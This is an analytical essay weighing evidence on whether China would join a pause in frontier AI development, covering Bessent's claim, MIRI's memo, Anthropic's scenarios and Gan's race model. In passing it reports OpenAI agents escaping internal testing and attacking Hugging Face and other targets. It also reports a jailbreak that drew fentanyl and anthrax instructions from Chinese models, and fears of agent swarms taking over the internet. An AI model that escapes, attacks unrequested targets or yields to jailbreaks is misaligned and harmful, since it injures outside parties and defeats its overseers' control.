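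One way to test a claim about China's intentions is to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false, which is a plain version of the likelihood ratio. China's 2017 AI plan shows why this matters. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the plan to show that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to China to the same plan. China Media Project, a research group, points out that the plan named a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI. People can cite the plan for all three views, so it does little to settle which is right.

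People should say what would change their minds before the next piece of news arrives, because afterwards they can reconcile almost any news with what they already believe. A forecast with a deadline is the strictest way to do this, provided everyone agrees what would count. Suppose in October 2026 two people had bet on whether the United States and China would reach an agreement on AI by the end of the year. After the Shenzhen meeting, the one who bet yes could cite AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), while the other could cite Xinhua's account, which mentions no such agreement. A better bet would have been whether, by a given date, both governments would publish the same text committing each to stop training models above a stated amount of compute and naming who would check.

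### Three errors of judgement

Even careful analysts can misread good evidence through mirror imaging, the common mistake of assuming that a rival reasons as their own side does. CIA veteran Richards Heuer warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 1998, American intelligence failed to foresee India's nuclear tests, although the party that had just won power had promised to equip the country with nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody thinks like us" mindset.

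Transformer argues that American policymakers have made the same mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI). China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". This makes it less likely that Beijing shares Silicon Valley's view of AGI as a finish line, but it isn't conclusive, because the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will explore paths to general AI, and a secret project would not appear in any published strategy.

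Advocates of a pause can make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing fears a loss of control for the reasons they do. The Center for American Progress reasons from the Chinese Communist Party's interests instead. It suggests that the party would worry that an uncontrolled AI could cause nationwide chaos and threaten its rule. It also thinks the party expects the danger to come from an American company that rushes out a new model, because the party believes it has its own companies under control. This is a guess, but if it is right, the party would want an American pause much more than a Chinese one.

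In reactive devaluation, people think less of a proposal because a rival made it. The psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues tested this in the 1980s by asking pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Among people told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

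Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran similar tests with peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews thought less of a plan written by Israelis when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. People can also react this way to domestic rivals. Jewish hawks, but not doves, thought a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people. An American president who proposed a pause might therefore lose some support simply because other Americans dislike him.

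It is sensible to discount a proposal somewhat because a rival supports it. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, a rival's support for it gives them information. If Beijing offered a pause, it might have noticed an advantage that Washington had missed. The remedy is to look for that advantage. An official who rejects China's text but would accept the same text from an ally should be able to identify the provision that is dangerous coming from China.

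Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions. The post attacked Anthropic, but it also made two demands that an American who stopped reading at the attack could have missed. It said that the United States must first prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress found that the United States had already met much of this demand. Washington had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. CCTV also wanted negotiators to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, which the think tank considered a necessary starting point for serious talks.

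Analysts can also interpret whatever a rival does as hostile, which leaves the rival little it can do to change their minds. In a 1962 study, the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed public statements about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Dulles thought that Soviet behaviour had become less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure, and his overall opinion of the Soviet government hardly improved. After Moscow announced large troop cuts in 1956, he said he would rather the soldiers stood guard than made atomic bombs.

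Some people also treat opposite actions by China as evidence of the same intention. If Beijing buys American chips, they say it is racing, and if it turns them down, they say it is building its own supply so that it can race later. Suspicion can still be right, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows, but it is a mistake to hold a suspicion that no conduct could weaken.

### Who gains from a claim

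Transformer's investigation is the most detailed account here of how companies have used the story of a race with China. It describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's second inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

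Other companies have used the story to resist regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

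Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, telling them that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." Because the claim was about a specific programme, the officials could have tested it by asking Altman how he knew.

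This is good evidence that companies have used the race story to seek money and weaker rules. It doesn't show how many votes or contracts they won by using the story, or that the story is false. Companies have also used the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

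Transformer discloses that it has interests of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supported research centres that influenced the Biden administration's approach to China. The article is largely based on a forthcoming paper by the article's author, Transformer's editor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and another researcher, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans have largely invented the race.

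Officials who dislike regulation also gain if the public believes China won't stop, because domestic limits then look like surrender. In August 2026 Trump warned that opposition to data centres could give China the upper hand, according to Bloomberg. Bessent told a congressional committee that letting large laboratories capture regulation "will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

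Campaigners for a treaty have the opposite incentive. MIRI's draft agreement needs China's signature, so the institute has a reason to conclude that China is willing to sign. The Chinese authorities gain from looking responsible. China Media Project found an expert commentary, published with one edition of China's AI safety framework, saying the framework would build international trust and so lay "the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally".

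If someone benefits from a claim being believed, that is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate crime, for example, and we can find out whether it does by looking at the crime figures.

### Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause"

Bessent did not say whom he meant by "the Chinese", what kind of pause they would refuse, or for how long. He told the committee that he manages the relationship with China on AI, so he has better access to evidence than most people and may know of private refusals. But he cited none, and he made the remark twelve days before his long September meeting with He Lifeng.

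Some of his other statements make a firm refusal look less likely. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he attributed the AI talks to the American lead and doubted they would be the same if China were as far ahead. By his account, China's willingness to talk depends on its position, and its refusal to pause might too. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he said the need to manage new risks would grow as AI advanced. He did not say in any of these remarks what would change his mind about a pause.

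The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could do serious harm. The proposal isn't an offer to pause, but a government that rejected every limit would have had little reason to make it, unless it only wanted to look cooperative.

At most, the evidence supports the claim that Beijing won't stop first and alone, and that it has given no public sign it would accept a pause while American chip controls remain. Bessent's conclusion also requires that Beijing would reject a verified mutual pause on balanced terms, which has not been proved.

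A Chinese official could make a similar claim about the United States, with plenty of support. Trump used his visit to Shenzhen to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the official would have to say whom in America he meant. Trump has about two years left in office, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing attributes the latest chip limits to divisions within his administration. Chinese analysts also watch American elections for signs of change. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Republican setbacks in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

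### MIRI's promising signals

MIRI published its memo in July 2026 to show that the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures want to coordinate on AI. The memo makes clear who they are by naming the speakers and citing sources for their words. The speakers include Premier Li Qiang, who called in 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

The memo is much less useful for judging what kind of pause China might accept, because none of the official statements proposes one. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest in 2023, when he said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was talking about evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle, and being able to switch off a dangerous system is different from agreeing not to train a better one.

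Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the only person in the memo who has signed a call for a pause, the March 2023 open letter against giant AI experiments. He is a scientist and can't commit the government. He also appears in four of the memo's twelve entries, so counting each of those entries as a separate signal would count him four times.

MIRI's memo includes only encouraging evidence. It mentions Xi's promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024 but not China's rejection of an American proposal on the same subject six months earlier. It mentions the general declaration on AI safety that China signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but not the later summits on military AI where China declined to sign more detailed texts. Someone else could compile an equally one-sided memo of China's refusals. Beijing would probably have made most of the statements cited in the memo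 whether it wanted binding limits or only a good reputation.

One entry describes an April 2026 panel at which Yi Zeng and Xue Lan spoke with Senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI saw it as a promising signal. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and that the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project linked his call for regulation to a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres. Neither reaction depends much on whether the scientists' warnings were correct.

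China Media Project recommends checking China's words against its conduct. Its researchers used an old and simple trick to make DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model give instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax. This suggests Chinese companies had neglected basic safeguards despite close government supervision. The result is weaker evidence about whether China would agree to a pause, because a government could tolerate poor safeguards on today's models and still want to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

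MIRI's evidence supports the claim that senior Chinese officials have said for years that AI could escape human control and that countries should agree on rules, preferably through the United Nations. That is good evidence against the view that Beijing won't discuss the subject. It does not prove that these officials would accept a halt to training, foreign inspectors, or a limit that held back China's best companies.

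### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Communist Party uses them for repression, hacking and military advantage.

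The paper is about the party, but much of its evidence concerns companies. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia. Those companies want more compute. The party may want it for the same purposes, but it may care more about spreading AI through the economy, as much of its spending and policy suggests.

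Anthropic is in a good position to know who has been copying its models and what it takes to train one, but it has no obvious special knowledge of what agreement Chinese leaders would sign. It also treats Chinese sources unevenly. It believes executives who say that chip controls hurt them, but suspects officials who call the controls futile of "angling to influence US policymakers". It may be right about both, but one of the executives it quotes was arguing that China should import American chips, so he had a reason to emphasize the harm the controls did.

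The paper's estimate of Chinese chip production is easy to test. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If Huawei does far better, Anthropic's case for tighter controls will weaken. The paper's claims about Chinese intentions are harder to test, because both of its scenarios depend mainly on what Washington does. Neither scenario has Beijing racing harder in response to tighter controls, or agreeing with Washington on a limit.

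Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from a crackdown on copying. Critics also accuse it of inconsistency. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, and the change doesn't show which view is right. Anthropic has since said that the industry should adopt, as soon as possible, a verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

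*2028* doesn't discuss a pause, so it doesn't prove that China would refuse one. It does support the narrower claims that American companies have a large advantage in compute, that some Chinese progress depends on American chips and models, and that cutting off that access would probably widen the gap for a time. It also gives serious reasons to worry about what the party would do with the world's best AI. Anthropic also says that talks with China on safety are most promising when the United States has a large lead, but the paper offers no evidence for this. A China that had fallen two years behind might bargain, as Chris McGuire expects, or it might put all its effort into catching up.

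## Whether the United States could pause if China did not

If Bessent is right that Beijing would reject even a verified mutual pause on balanced terms, his conclusion still depends on his fourth premise, that the United States should not stop if China will not. China's refusal does not settle this, though officials often talk as if it did. Because the United States is ahead, there is still the question of how long it could stop before China caught up, and whether continuing would be more dangerous than stopping.

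### What America might lose

*Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr, Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and seriously harm the security of every American family. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

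If China took the lead, its hackers and armed forces might have better AI systems than America's, and America might never regain its advantage. Even Dario Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, has written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

A pause might also weaken America in negotiations. Bessent has said that Beijing wanted to talk about AI because of the American lead, so a smaller lead could make Chinese negotiators less willing. In a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, the legal research institute LawAI argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over military technology is. Soviet history gives each view some support. Moscow became more interested in limiting missile defences as it caught up, but it agreed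 to scrap its medium-range missiles only after the United States had deployed its own in Europe.

Johnson added that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. China would gain as much ground if every American company slowed down voluntarily as it would if Congress ordered them to, so his objection must be partly to government control. A voluntary slowdown does have one advantage in a race, because companies could end it in a day, while Congress might take months to repeal a law.

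### When racing is the better choice

The payoffs in Gan's model, used earlier to work out China's incentives, can also be used to test Bessent's fourth premise. Suppose that China advances whatever the United States does, and that the United States can either race or wait until the contest is over. With the illustrative values, racing is worth 1.0 to the United States and waiting is worth 0.6, so it should race. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 20% when only China advances, racing remains the better choice as long as the chance when both advance is below about 53%. A person can therefore think a race is quite dangerous and still accept the premise.

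The answer also depends on how much the lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If control of AI is worth half as much as Gan assumes, racing is worth only 0.4, and the United States should wait even though China would get all the control.

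Both calculations compare racing with waiting until the end, an option few people recommend. Astral Codex Ten complains that opponents of a pause keep attacking a unilateral pause when almost nobody wants one. The campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would have to sign. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then other countries.

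America would lose no ground if China refused a conditional offer to pause. The offer could stay open, and China might reconsider after a serious accident. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the supporter of a pause suggests that the two countries agree in advance on red lines that would start a pause and green lines that would end it.

### How long a leader could stop

A leader could also pause for a limited time without any agreement, using part of its lead to make its systems safer. How long it could pause depends on how fast the follower would catch up.

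In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower progresses by doing its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion initially supplies 81% of its progress, but there is less to pick up as the follower gets closer to the leader.

The table gives a simplified version with constant research speeds and measures the gap in months of progress at the follower's original speed. At first the follower gets 0.8 of each month's progress from the leader's ideas and 0.2 from its own research.

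| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Progress per month from diffusion | Progress per month from own research | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3.8 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 8.2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 12.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and takes more than eight to close the second. In Gan's notation, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ. The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, and it is 4 in the table. The rate δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, about 13%.

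A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would not slow down as it approached the leader, so it would catch up in about six months. If diffusion initially supplied 41% of its progress, catching up would take 7.6 months.

These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of China. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to slow down, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the simplified version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%. Citing the 81% as evidence that America has a year to spare is therefore circular, because Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time in order to calculate it.

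### What a pause would buy

Gan also estimates how different kinds of American restraint would change the risk of catastrophe while the follower races. The scenario starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a company spends half its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers.

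The estimates depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes. Gan's main version assumes that the winner can end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by a defensive intervention. In the alternative version, the other country continues its own programme, with all the risks that involves.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Does it stay ahead? | Chance of catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
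|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | Just | 29% | 94% |
| Stops for 12 months and only serves customers | No | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | Yes | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps racing but raises safety research to 25% | Yes | 57% | 99% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk passes a ceiling | Yes | 97% | 99% |
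| Uses older models to do its research | Yes | 87% | 97% |

If the winner of the AI race can end the danger, a one-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 27%, and a one-year unilateral pause cuts it almost as much. China's participation matters more for longer pauses, because if China also paused, the leader could stop for two years without being overtaken, and the chance would fall to 7%. If the leader stops training but does no safety research, it loses its lead and most of the pause's benefit.

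If China carries on, a unilateral American pause hardly helps, since it does little to make Chinese AI safer. Sharing safety research could make it safer. After a 12-month American pause, the chance of catastrophe would be 62% instead of 94% if China learned about safety as fast as the United States does at full speed, and 47% if China adopted half of America's safety progress. The United States could publish much of that research without a treaty, though it couldn't make Chinese companies use it.

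### When slowing down backfires

The last two policies in the table would make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk above that of a full-speed race. Leaving the follower aside, a risk ceiling reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and using older models for research reduces it to 68%.

Both policies delay the leader most near the end, when its models are most powerful and each month is most dangerous. The follower uses that time to catch up in AI capability, but by assumption its safety knowledge has grown only half as fast as the leader's. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's AI accounts for 47 percentage points of the 97% chance of catastrophe, compared with 13 points of the 80% chance in a race.

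Johnson could fairly cite this result against a badly designed law. The result doesn't support racing at full speed, because a pause at the start of the same scenario sharply reduces the risk. The best time to pause also depends on the speed of development. If the scenario takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time for a unilateral pause is almost 15 months in, and the chance of catastrophe with that pause is still 49%, compared with 87% in a race. Gan does not offer any of these percentages as a forecast.

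### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

If Chinese companies learn by distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they also benefit from following because they can use methods that American companies have already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

The article puts China six to seven months behind. It cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By IFP's figures, distillation halves that lead. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, uses the same compute ratio to argue that China could not keep up without American help, so the two articles aren't independent evidence.

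This dependence makes the likely outcome of a slowdown less one-sided than Sacks suggests. According to ChinaTalk, limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

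If American companies waited longer to release finished models, they might not lose any of their lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to copy. But the delay would not slow development inside American companies. It also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI was testing them internally at the time.

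The argument would weaken if American companies stopped the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If they don't, Chinese companies may fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them as much.

### Amodei's plan

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to adopt them before the dangers warranted them. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

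He gave two reasons for the change: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, to check their safety practices and report incidents.
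2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and checks on the pace of progress, with government help where they need it.
3. Countries coordinate worldwide, including with China, and perhaps set a "speed limit" on how fast AI can improve itself.

Only the third step needs China's agreement. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei put the speed limit in the global step. That makes sense given Gan's results, because a limit on the United States alone might let China catch up at the most dangerous moment.

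Under Amodei's proposal, companies would go on training better models, so it is not a pause. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" and use it for safety research, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*.

In the meantime, he wants tighter controls on China to protect the American lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked Washington not to sell China advanced AI chips, and to act against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Exame reports that he also wants to stop the theft of model weights. He thinks democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

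### Caution and containment

A sound argument for the chip controls is that if China will not agree to slow down, America can be cautious only while it is ahead, and a longer lead allows a longer pause. In Gan's example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the diffusion of ideas, a stand-in for better security at American companies, extends it to 14.9 months. If the leader used all the extra time to extend its pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 24% with the first measure and to 18% with the second.

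The controls also make Amodei's third step harder. According to Sputnik, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei admits global pacing needs China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, objected that Amodei had put safety, national security and commercial interests in the same framework. A Chinese official who already suspects that slowing down is a form of containment would find support for that view in Amodei's essay.

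Amodei could reply that China was rejecting limits on AI before he wrote it, and that America can't give up its protection in return for cooperation that may never come. But if the goal is a lead "as large as possible", Beijing can't tell when the controls would end. Washington could reduce the conflict by saying which controls it would relax under a verified mutual pause. That would give China a reason to negotiate while leaving America protected if China refused.

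Protecting American models from theft should also be easier to justify than restricting chips. It does more to preserve the lead in Gan's example, and every company keeps some secrets from its competitors. Beijing would still object to accusations of copying, but it would struggle to demand access to American model weights as a condition of cooperation.

Tighter controls could also harm American industries outside AI. NDTV reports that Washington is wary of provoking China into restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Whether controls could make an American slowdown safe therefore depends partly on how much retaliation Washington will accept.

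### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after their models hacked outside organisations. If Chinese companies had slowed down in response, that would have been evidence against Bessent's claim. Exame reports that they were speeding up in mid-September. On 13 September the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion). It planned to spend 60% of this on its next model and on a system that could train itself entirely.

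Z.ai's fundraising is poor evidence of a response to the pauses, because a company usually needs months to arrange so much funding. Z.ai would probably have raised the money whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had done that summer.

Pauses like these are very weak evidence of what China would do. They were short and covered only two companies, while other American companies could go on training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made an offer that China could accept or refuse. The Chinese government would have had no reason to announce a pause in those few weeks, whether it wanted a mutual pause or was determined to race. If DeepSeek had stopped training for two weeks after an accident, the US government would have been very unlikely to tell American companies to stop too.

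The pauses are better evidence about the fourth premise. Two leading companies stopped some of their work without waiting for China, and a delay of a few weeks is small compared with a lead of six months or more. That doesn't show that the United States could safely stop for a year, which would give up much more of that lead.

To learn how China would respond to a pause, Washington would need to have all the leading American companies stop training for several months, have outsiders verify that they had stopped, and name the step it wanted in return. For example, it could ask Beijing to postpone Chinese companies' largest training runs and say in advance when American training would restart if Beijing did nothing.
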